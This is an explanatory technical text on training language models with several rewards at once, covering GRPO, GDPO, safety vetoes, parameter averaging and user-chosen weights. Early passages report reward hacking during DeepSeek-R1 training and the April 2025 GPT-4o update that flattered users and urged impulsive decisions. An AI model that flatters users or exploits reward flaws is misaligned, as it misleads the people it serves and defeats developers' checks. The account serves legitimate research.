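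No single response receives all three terms. DeepSeek-AI also divided the general prompts into a helpfulness set and a safety set, each with its own reward model. It trained the helpfulness model on pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, to guard against length bias. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", so that model scores one response at a time.

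Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the balance between the two goals depends on the mix of prompts. Nobody had to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. But a bare refusal to a safety prompt can score as well as an answer that is both safe and useful, and answers to helpfulness prompts aren't scored for safety.

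DeepSeek-AI used the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. A graph in the paper's supplement shows the reward from the helpfulness model rising during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, falls. DeepSeek-AI blames biases or errors in the reward model but does not describe the answers that exploited them.

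The full stage changed R1's scores as follows.

| Benchmark | Before the last stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 |

With the short exposure to preference rewards, chat scores rose sharply and coding scores did not fall. However, part of the gain on ArenaHard may come from similar judging in training and evaluation. A language model grades that benchmark, and DeepSeek-AI used ArenaHard's prompt format when its own judge compared answers for the helpfulness model.

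### How a new signal weakened an old one

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on many reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. An update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's first explanation, reproduced in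 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it alone. An invented example shows how such changes can add up. Suppose the existing reward scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the honest answer by about 148. A change that favours the flattering answer by 0.3 points reduces the gap to 0.2 and the factor to 7.4, so honesty still wins comfortably. A second change of the same size makes the gap −0.1, and the policy now favours flattery by 2.7 to 1. Testing either change alone would not have revealed the reversal. (OpenAI published no weights, and some of its changes concerned memory and fresher data instead of rewards, so the real arithmetic was different.)

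OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The model did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward also used. A policy that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore have done well on both the reward and the trial. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and has since said it will add one.

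### What GRPO loses when it adds first

When developers use GRPO with several rewards, they usually add the rewards for each response and then compute advantages from the totals. Like any single reward, the total doesn't show which goals a response met. Dividing by the standard deviation to get the advantages also removes information about how far apart the totals were.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates the second loss with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose one response fails both checks and the other passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better response instead passes both checks, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. The better response therefore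 gets no more encouragement for passing both checks than for passing one.

With only two responses, the update has the right direction but the wrong size. In larger groups, losing track of which goals a response met can matter more. In *BalCapRL*, an Apple paper on image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that for a fixed set of competing responses, GRPO's advantage depends only on the total reward, even when the scores are continuous instead of pass or fail.

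The size of the update also depends on whether the goals tend to rise together. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the variance of a sum:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big)=\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(r_k)+2\sum_{k<l}\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_l).$$

The covariance of two rewards is positive if responses that score well on one tend to score well on the other, and negative if they tend to score badly on the other. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and are perfectly correlated, their total has a standard deviation of 2, and a response whose total is one point above average gets an advantage of 0.5. If their correlation is −0.5, the total has a standard deviation of 1, and the same response gets an advantage of 1. So for the same lead in total reward, GRPO takes larger steps where the goals conflict. A reward with a wide numerical range can also account for most of the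 total's variance, as in one example with three rewards where a single reward accounts for 91%.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, changes the order of the two steps. It computes an advantage for each reward within the group and then adds the advantages:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{s_k}.$$

Here r_{k,i} is response i's score on reward k, and r̄_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of that reward in the group. Developers choose the weight w_k. In the example with two responses, when the totals are 0 and 1, the responses differ on one check, which contributes ±0.71, and the other check contributes nothing. When the totals are 0 and 2, both checks contribute, and the advantages are ±1.41.

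The algorithm then subtracts the average advantage across the whole training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This keeps the updates from growing as developers add more rewards. Without this step, some of the team's training runs failed to converge.

GDPO still adds up weighted rewards, but the effective weight of each one is w_k/s_k, which changes from prompt to prompt. As in GRPO with a single pass-or-fail reward, dividing by s_k raises the weight most when nearly all or nearly none of the responses in the group pass. GDPO therefore gives as much extra weight to a goal that the policy almost always meets as to one that it rarely meets.

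Normalising each reward separately also fails to distinguish some combinations. Liu, Dong and colleagues give a case with three responses, where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. Each response's rewards add up to 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. They state that GDPO's are not. But the second reward is one minus the first, so with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel and GDPO's advantages are also zero.

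A simpler remedy would be to drop the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The advantages in the two-response example would then be ±0.5 and ±1. The NVIDIA team compared all three methods on tool calling, where a model chooses a function and fills in its arguments. One reward measured the correctness of the call on a scale from −3 to 3, and another was 1 if the format was right and 0 otherwise. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are averages over five runs.

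| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format, which the team attributes to unstable training. GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller with the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

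### Correct answers in 4,000 tokens

Correctness and brevity conflict more directly. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics with two equally weighted rewards. A response earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, then the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
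|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% over | 23.1%, 10.8% over | 29.4%, 6.5% over |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% over | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% over | 54.6%, 2.5% over | 56.9%, 0.1% over |

Both methods nearly eliminated long responses, and both lost accuracy compared with the untrained model, although GDPO lost less. For the 7B model, the gap between the two methods is 2.9 percentage points, or less than one problem out of 30. (The team did average over 16 attempts at each problem.)

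On the other four benchmarks, which are easier, the 7B model was slightly more accurate with GDPO than with GRPO on two and slightly less accurate on the other two. GDPO produced fewer over-long responses in every comparison, so the team's claim that it consistently does better holds for length. For accuracy, the clearest gains are with the 1.5B model, which improved on all five benchmarks.

The 1.5B model's training curves suggest why accuracy suffered. Under both methods, the policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered, more strongly under GDPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall again and its longest responses grew sharply, while GDPO kept improving.

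### Why lowering the weight changed little

To make length count for less, the team lowered its weight to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the 7B model, while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of over-long responses on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

Liu, Dong and colleagues explain that length was the much easier goal. A policy can learn to stop before 4,000 tokens far sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems, so even a modest reward for stopping is enough. A reward's weight sets how much each point counts, but indicates little about how hard a point is to earn.

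Under GRPO, the weight can also cancel out. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this for groups in which every response has the same main reward. For example, if a group contains four wrong answers, two short and two long, a length weight of 1 gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a weight of 0.25 gives 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the weight. On a problem that the policy always fails, GRPO would therefore train it toward shorter answers just as strongly with a tiny length weight as with a large one.

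This cancellation probably explains only part of NVIDIA's result. GDPO applies the weight after dividing, so the weight doesn't cancel within the group, yet GDPO's response lengths hardly changed either. The team also used a sampling method that normally discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Another option is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. The new length reward is

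$$\tilde r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the response is correct and within the limit,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The effect is easiest to see in a group with one response of each kind. These advantages use the population standard deviation, and the GDPO values are from before the batch step.

| Response | Total, plain length reward | GRPO | GDPO | Total, conditional reward | GRPO | GDPO |
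|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2 | +1.41 | +2.00 | 2 | +1.51 | +2.73 |
| Correct, long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.58 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | −1.41 | −2.00 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.58 |

With the plain reward, a short wrong answer scores the same as a long correct one. Normalising the two rewards separately doesn't break the tie in this group, because they have the same spread. The conditional reward breaks it because a wrong answer gets no reward for being short.

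With this conditional reward, the 7B model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy on AIME, and 12.3% of its responses exceeded the length limit. It was more accurate and far more concise than the untrained model. The model trained with GRPO and the same reward reached 53.3%, with 29.2% of responses over the limit. Changing the reward and changing the normalisation each helped, and doing both worked best.

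The conditional reward controlled length less tightly than the plain reward, with which GDPO had left only 0.2% of responses over the limit. Under the conditional reward, the model has no incentive to keep wrong answers short, and it gives many wrong answers on AIME. But developers could again adjust length by changing the reward's weight. As they lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of over-long responses rose steadily.

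The team also trained the 7B model on programming problems, with rewards for the share of tests passed, for conditional brevity and for code that runs without errors. On problems from CodeContests, adding the third reward to GDPO cut the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile from 13.2% to 2.5%. The share of tests passed hardly changed, going from 65.8% to 65.6%. GRPO with all three rewards also passed 65.6% of tests, but more of its responses were too long (19.3%, against 15.8% for GDPO).

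### Results from other teams

Other researchers have found both larger and smaller benefits from separate normalisation. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rewards, including ones for formatting, syntax, passing the tests, similarity to a reference program and speed. They averaged the share of problems solved over four benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
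|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO and GRPO tied at three of the four sizes. CorrGRPO, the team's own method, adds the rewards first, as GRPO does, but replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations. This keeps rewards with a large numerical range from dominating the divisor and preserves the relative weights the developers set. CorrGRPO's lead suggests that GRPO's problems with several rewards may come partly from how it scales the total, not only from adding the rewards first.

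Ye and colleagues saw a much larger benefit from normalising rewards separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to caption images, with rewards for accurate details, for covering what a reference caption mentions and for good language. On CaptionQA, which tests whether a caption contains enough to answer questions about the image, the model scored 70.0 before this training. Training raised the score to 75.0 when each reward was normalised separately, but lowered it to 67.0 when the rewards were added first.

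They also removed one reward at a time. Without the language reward, CaptionQA rose slightly, to 76.3, but the captions became nearly twice as long and did much worse in head-to-head comparisons of overall quality. Captions outside the permitted length range earned no language reward, so removing that reward also removed the method's length limit. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of rewarding fluency from that of limiting length.

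*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs and lessons, describes four unsuccessful attempts at GDPO with several rewards. One was unstable, another ran out of memory after about 213 steps, and none beat a baseline in which the extra rewards depended on correctness. Some of these failures came from the implementation, so they are weak evidence against GDPO itself. The collection concludes that normalising every reward blindly can drown out correctness, and it recommends that developers make secondary rewards conditional on correctness. NVIDIA's own results with the conditional length reward support that recommendation.

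*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that agents trained with GRPO collapsed when researchers added a reward for predictions to the reward for completing a task. Agents trained on the same combined reward with PPO and two other algorithms that don't divide by each group's standard deviation did not collapse. When all the attempts at a task earn nearly the same task reward, that division magnifies any small differences that remain, including those from the added reward. Normalising each reward separately did worse in these experiments than only subtracting the mean, whereas NVIDIA found the opposite on tool calling. The best normalisation seems to depend on the rewards involved.

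### Weights chosen by the prompt

In all of these methods, developers pick the weights, and one set of weights may not suit every prompt. For example, safety matters far more in a question about mixing chemicals than in a request for help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that chooses the weights based on the prompt.

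ArmoRM first predicts 19 separate ratings for a response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small "gating" network then reads the model's internal representation of the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The final reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\tilde r_k(x,y),$$

where g_k(x) is the weight on objective k for prompt x. The tilde marks a correction for length. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative could not have cancelled that bias. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, chosen so that the correlation with verbosity was zero on a reference dataset.

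On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size and 89.3 for a model with about 40 times as many parameters. ArmoRM was more accurate than the Bradley–Terry model on reasoning (97.3% vs. 86.4%) and safety (92.2% vs. 87.8%), but less accurate on ordinary chat (96.9% vs. 99.4%). Wang and colleagues did not test the 19 ratings with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gating.

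The separate ratings also let developers see why a response scored well. If most of its score came from verbosity, they could lower the weight on verbosity. But the policy still receives a single number, and the weights are fixed for any one prompt. The gating network learned its weights from preference pairs using the Bradley–Terry loss, so they reflect the preferences of whichever people or models made those comparisons. The team evaluated ArmoRM only as a reward model, without training a policy on it.

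### Weights that change during training

If brevity is easy to learn and correctness is hard, training with fixed weights keeps rewarding brevity long after the policy has learned it. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weights during training. It tests two ways of doing this in mathematics, using pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

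One method keeps the weights people have chosen but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the policy extends the Pareto front. The method measures this using the hypervolume, the size of the region that the versions found so far dominate. With two objectives, this size is an area on a graph.

This method should have almost no effect in standard GRPO, because the factor is the same for every response in a group and GRPO's advantages don't change when all the rewards are multiplied by the same factor. The GRPO results were mixed, with higher accuracy under two sets of weights and lower accuracy under the third. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm in which the factor doesn't cancel this way, accuracy, length and clarity all improved under two of the three sets of weights.

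The other method needs no preferences from people. For each objective i, it computes the gradient ∇J_i, the direction in which the parameters should move to improve that objective, and then an influence score:

$$I_i=\Big\langle \nabla J_i,\;\sum_k \nabla J_k\Big\rangle=\|\nabla J_i\|^2+\sum_{k\neq i}\langle \nabla J_i,\nabla J_k\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions. An objective scores highly if the policy still has much to learn about it, or if learning it helps with the others. The algorithm multiplies each weight by exp(ηI_i/μ), where η and μ control how fast the weights change, then rescales them to add up to 1. If three objectives start with equal weights and their exponents are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1, the new weights are about 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27.

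In training, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, the resulting models averaged 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per response. The best fixed weighting had the same accuracy but used 831 tokens. The answers became shorter even though the weight on conciseness had fallen, another sign that a goal's weight is a poor predictor of the result. With another algorithm, RLOO, the dynamic weights gave shorter and clearer answers, but the most accurate fixed weighting was one percentage point more accurate.

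The gains were small for Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter responses consistently meant lower accuracy. Changing weights can stop training from wasting effort on a goal the policy has already learned, but it can't remove a conflict the model can't resolve.

The influence score also measures how useful an objective is for training, not how much people care about it. If the gradient for safety points against the gradients for the other objectives, safety's score can be negative, and the algorithm will then lower its weight relative to the others. Lu and colleagues got good results generating database queries with accuracy and security as the two objectives, but a developer with a firm safety requirement would still need to prevent this rule from lowering safety's weight.

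### Keeping safety out of the sum

When developers add rewards together, a high enough score for helpfulness can make up for a failure on safety. A large enough bonus for passing a safety check prevents this in the summed reward, but it doesn't fully solve the problem in GRPO.

Suppose that all four responses to a prompt are unsafe and one of them is also helpful. All four get the same safety reward, so it doesn't affect their advantages, whatever its weight. The helpful response gets an advantage of +1.73, so training makes that unsafe response more likely.

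GDPO can reverse the intended order. In a group of 16 responses, for example, eight might be safe and only one helpful, with the helpful one unsafe. If both qualities are scored pass or fail and safety has twice the weight of helpfulness, adding the rewards first gives each safe but unhelpful answer 2 points and the helpful, unsafe one 1 point. GDPO normalizes each reward before adding, so the helpful answer gets a large boost because helpfulness is rare in the group. Its advantage is −2 + 3.87 = 1.87, higher than the 2 − 0.26 = 1.74 for each safe answer.

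Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, take safety out of the sum altogether. They trained a model to act as a caregiver for people with dementia, in conversations with a simulated patient. A judge model marks each conversation as safe or unsafe, and the advantage is

$$A_i=\begin{cases}A_i^{\text{perf}} & \text{if the conversation is safe,}\\ -\lambda & \text{if it is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

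A_i^perf combines all the other rewards, and λ is a fixed penalty. An unsafe conversation loses any reward it earned for good care, and if every conversation in a group is unsafe, they all get a negative advantage. Given how the team scales the other rewards, a safe conversation can have an advantage as low as −5, so λ must exceed 5 to guarantee that every unsafe conversation ranks below every safe one.

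| Method | Unsafe conversations | Quality of care (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all rewards added | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| Full method without the veto | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| Full method | 2.1% | 0.82 |

The full method also rewards the caregiver at each turn for reducing the patient's distress or resistance, and compares responses by rank instead of raw score. Adding the veto to plain GDPO made care slightly worse, which the team attributes to a more cautious policy. In the full method, the veto cut unsafe conversations by more than two-thirds without measurably worsening care, perhaps because the rewards at each turn gave the policy more guidance on how to help safely.

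The veto applies to each conversation, so many safe conversations can't make up for an unsafe one, whereas they can when a constraint limits only the average. But if the judge misses an unsafe conversation, that conversation keeps its full reward, and training would reinforce it. The veto also treats borderline and catastrophic lapses alike, so developers have to decide before training begins how serious a lapse must be to trigger it.

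## Can one model let its users choose the trade-off?

Weighted sums, constraints and vetoes fix the balance between objectives before anyone uses the model. To let users choose that balance, a developer needs either several models or one model whose behaviour changes with the weights a user sets. The methods differ mainly in how many models they train: one for each set of weights, one for each objective, or just one.

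### One model for every set of weights

The most direct method, called MORLHF (multi-objective RLHF), trains a separate policy on each weighted sum of the objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, this takes 11 training runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Coarser steps would require fewer runs, but Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups* that a small change in the weights can lead to a very different policy.

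To judge a method that uses less compute than separate training, researchers have to compare the whole fronts that the two produce. The usual measure is again the hypervolume, the area that a front dominates. Suppose three policies average (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and we choose (0, 0), which is worse than all of them, as the reference point. Each policy dominates the rectangle between the reference point and its own scores. The rectangles have areas of 4, 9 and 4, but because they overlap, they cover only 11 in total. A fourth policy at (2, 2) would add nothing because it lies inside the covered region, while one at (3.5, 2.5) would raise the total to 11.75.

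Changing the reference point can change which front scores higher. Measured from (0, 0), a front consisting of (3, 3) alone covers an area of 9, and a front consisting of (1, 4) and (4, 1) covers 7. Measured from (−2, −2), the areas are 25 and 27, so the second front scores higher. Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weights produced which policy. A model that gave its most harmless answers to users who asked for helpfulness, and its most helpful answers to users who asked for harmlessness, would get the same hypervolume as one that did what they asked.

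### Averaging the parameters

Rewarded Soups trains one policy per objective. All the policies start from the same model, and each learns from a single reward. To serve a user with weights λ, the method averages their parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\theta_i .$$

Changing the weights then takes some arithmetic and no training, and the averaged model runs as fast as any one of its ingredients.

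A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two networks need not produce one that works, and it usually fails when the networks were trained from scratch. But networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to keep similar parameters, and weighted averages of them tend to work. Rame and colleagues hypothesise that, on every reward, the averaged model scores at least as well as the average of the original models' scores. If one summariser scores 10 for completeness and 2 for factual accuracy, and another scores 4 and 8, an equal mixture should score at least 7 for completeness and 5 for accuracy. They prove that this holds approximately in a simplified setting, and otherwise rely on experiments.

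In Rame and colleagues' tests with the language model LLaMA-7B, the averaged policies scored above the straight line between the two policies they were made from. For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, the researchers also trained separate policies on several weightings of completeness and factual accuracy. Here they measured hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news, against 0.340 for separate training, and 1.176 on Reddit, against 1.186. Two training runs therefore did about as well as one for each weighting. Their other text experiments are weaker evidence about sharp conflicts between objectives, because all the reward models in them measured whether an answer was adequate.

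The method has no general guarantee. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that the best policy for a given weighting need not be among the averaged models. One reason is that different parameters can compute the same function. An attention layer multiplies two matrices together, and flipping the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, just as −2 × −3 equals 2 × 3. Averaging a flipped copy with an unflipped one would make both matrices zero. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much, but smaller mismatches could still make the averaged model worse.

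### Mixing the probabilities

In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that averaging two networks' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, though it doubled the computation needed to run the model. Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding also combines predictions, and an idealised version of it can be derived from the KL-penalised objective.

For a single reward r_i, the policy that optimizes that objective is

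$$\pi_i(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_i(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z_i(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raise each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiply them:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

The weights sum to 1, so the reference model appears exactly once, and the denominator is the same for every response. What is left is the reference model multiplied by the exponential of the weighted reward over β. Up to normalisation, that is the optimal policy for the weighted sum. So

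$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}.$$

Anyone who has the single-objective policies can therefore build the policy for any weights without the reward models or more training. The derivation assumes that all the single-objective policies were trained with the same reference model and β, and that each reached its optimum.

Suppose that, for a risky question, a policy trained for helpfulness gives probabilities of 64% to a complete but dangerous answer, 32% to a careful one and 4% to a refusal. A policy trained for harmlessness gives the same answers 4%, 32% and 64%. With equal weights, the weighted products are 0.16, 0.32 and 0.16, which normalise to 25%, 50% and 25%. Averaging the probabilities would give 34%, 32% and 34%. The product favours the careful answer because both policies find it reasonably likely.

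The formula applies to whole responses, and normalising it would mean adding up every possible response. Multi-objective decoding instead multiplies the policies' probabilities for the next token, picks the token with the highest product, and repeats. This is only approximate. The exact probability of the next token y_t contains another factor:

$$\pi_w(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_i}\;\times\;\sum_{c}\prod_i \pi_i(c\mid x,y_{\le t})^{w_i},$$

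where c runs over all the ways the response could continue. With positive weights, the sum equals 1 if the policies agree completely about what comes next, and it shrinks as they disagree. Leaving it out does no harm only if it is the same for every candidate token.

Suppose each policy opens with "Sure" half the time and "Well" half the time. After "Well", they are identical. After "Sure", the helpful policy gives dangerous details 90% of the time and a safe version 10% of the time, and the harmless policy does the reverse. The sum after "Sure" is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6. With equal weights, the exact rule therefore gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, while the token-by-token rule gives it 50%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may worsen the results.

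It still did better than averaging parameters. Its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of Rewarded Soups when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally. Policies trained separately for each weighting of harmlessness and humour did better still. The main drawback is that every model being combined has to run for every token.

The ingredients can differ in size as long as they use the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness and the other for general answer quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the mixture scored 45.1% on a coding test, and the coding model alone scored 41.7%. With roughly equal weights, however, the mixture scored 22.0%, worse than any of its three ingredients. (The coding model had learned from examples and not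 from a reward, so the derivation does not strictly cover this case.)

### Writing the weights into the prompt

A language model's behaviour depends on its prompt, so a developer can train a single policy to respond to weights in the prompt. The developer then has to store and run only one model.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) lets users choose the trade-off by training one model, mainly with supervised training. It scores existing responses with each reward model, adds the scores to the prompts and trains the model to reproduce each response. When the model is used, a formula turns the user's weights into target scores. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that this requires knowing the range of each reward.

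MO-ODPO puts the weights themselves in the prompt. The policy writes two responses, and the one with the higher weighted reward is the winner. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the policy to make the winner more likely relative to the loser, without a separate reinforcement-learning step. The size of the difference in reward doesn't affect training. When Lee and colleagues tried the method on Llama-2-7B, the policy behaved almost the same whatever the weights. They attribute this to their setup, since the original experiments trained a larger model for longer and its behaviour did vary with the weights.

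MOC, which He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, introduce, also puts the weights in the prompt, but trains with PPO and adds a penalty:

$$-\max\!\Big(0,\;\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf r],\,\mathbf w\big)-\phi\Big).$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the policy's average scores **r** and the weights **w**, and φ is a tolerance. The penalty treats the weights as target scores. If a user gives humour a weight of 0.9 and the policy's average humour score is 2, the penalty pushes that score down. Since the weights are meant to measure how much each objective matters, not what score it should reach, the penalty makes sense only if developers scale the rewards to match the weights.

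MOC nevertheless had the highest hypervolume in its own paper's tests. For humour and helpfulness, it reached 14.2, compared with 6.7 for RiC and 6.8 for MORLHF. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it reached 10.2, compared with 9.3 for RiC and 9.0 for MORLHF. The comparison with MORLHF is somewhat unfair, because MORLHF used only five sets of weights while MOC used eleven, and extra points can never reduce a hypervolume.

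He and colleagues also tested whether the policy follows the weights, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the results are in the same order as the weights. MOC and MORLHF scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, while Rewarded Soups scored 1.00 and 0.96, and RiC scored 0.78 and 0.91. Kendall's tau measures only order, so a policy could score 1.00 even if moving from 10% to 90% humour made almost no difference.

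### MAESTRO: training on the weights that go worst

A policy that takes weights from its prompt has to train on some selection of weights, which developers usually fix in advance. Lee and colleagues tested three fixed selections using the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that add up to 1. With two objectives, the distribution has two parameters. Setting them to (1, 1) makes every pair of weights equally likely, (5, 5) makes nearly equal weights more likely, and (0.5, 0.5) makes extreme weights more likely.

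On Anthropic's dataset of assistant conversations, (5, 5) was the best of the three settings for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the Pareto front collapsed. A developer could find the right setting for each pair of objectives by trial and error, but which weights are difficult may also change as the policy improves.

MAESTRO adjusts the selection during training. A second optimiser, the adversary, changes the distribution to favour weights on which the policy currently scores badly. In symbols, training aims for

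$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where α stands for the Dirichlet parameters and J_w is the policy's average weighted reward when its prompt contains the weights w. Each round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws eight prompts and a set of weights for each. In the first round, every set of weights is equally likely.
2. It puts the weights in front of the prompt in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", adds a short description of each objective, and has the policy respond.
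3. Reward models score the responses on each objective. The algorithm converts each score to a soft rank between 0 and 1 within the batch, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate, and takes the weighted sum.
4. The adversary updates α to make weights with poor results more likely.
5. The algorithm draws 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and PPO trains the policy on the weighted sum of the original scores, with a KL penalty.

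The update in step 4 is

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow \alpha_i\,e^{-\eta g_i},\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}(R_j-\bar R)\big(\log w_{j,i}-\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big).$$

Here B is the number of responses, R_j is response j's weighted rank, R̄ is the average weighted rank, w_{j,i} is the weight on objective i in prompt j, and η is the step size. If responses did well when objective i had a high weight, g_i is positive, so α_i shrinks and high weights on that objective become rarer.

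In a batch of two, with α at (1, 1) and η at 0.1, a response to "80% harmless" might have a weighted rank of 0.7 and a response to "20% harmless" a weighted rank of 0.3. Then g is about 0.139 for harmlessness and −0.139 for helpfulness, so the new parameters are 0.986 and 1.014, and the average weight on harmlessness falls from 50% to 49.3%. If the policy does worst when the weights are nearly equal, both parameters grow and the distribution concentrates around equal weights. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the policy's weighted score was lowest at nearly equal weights.

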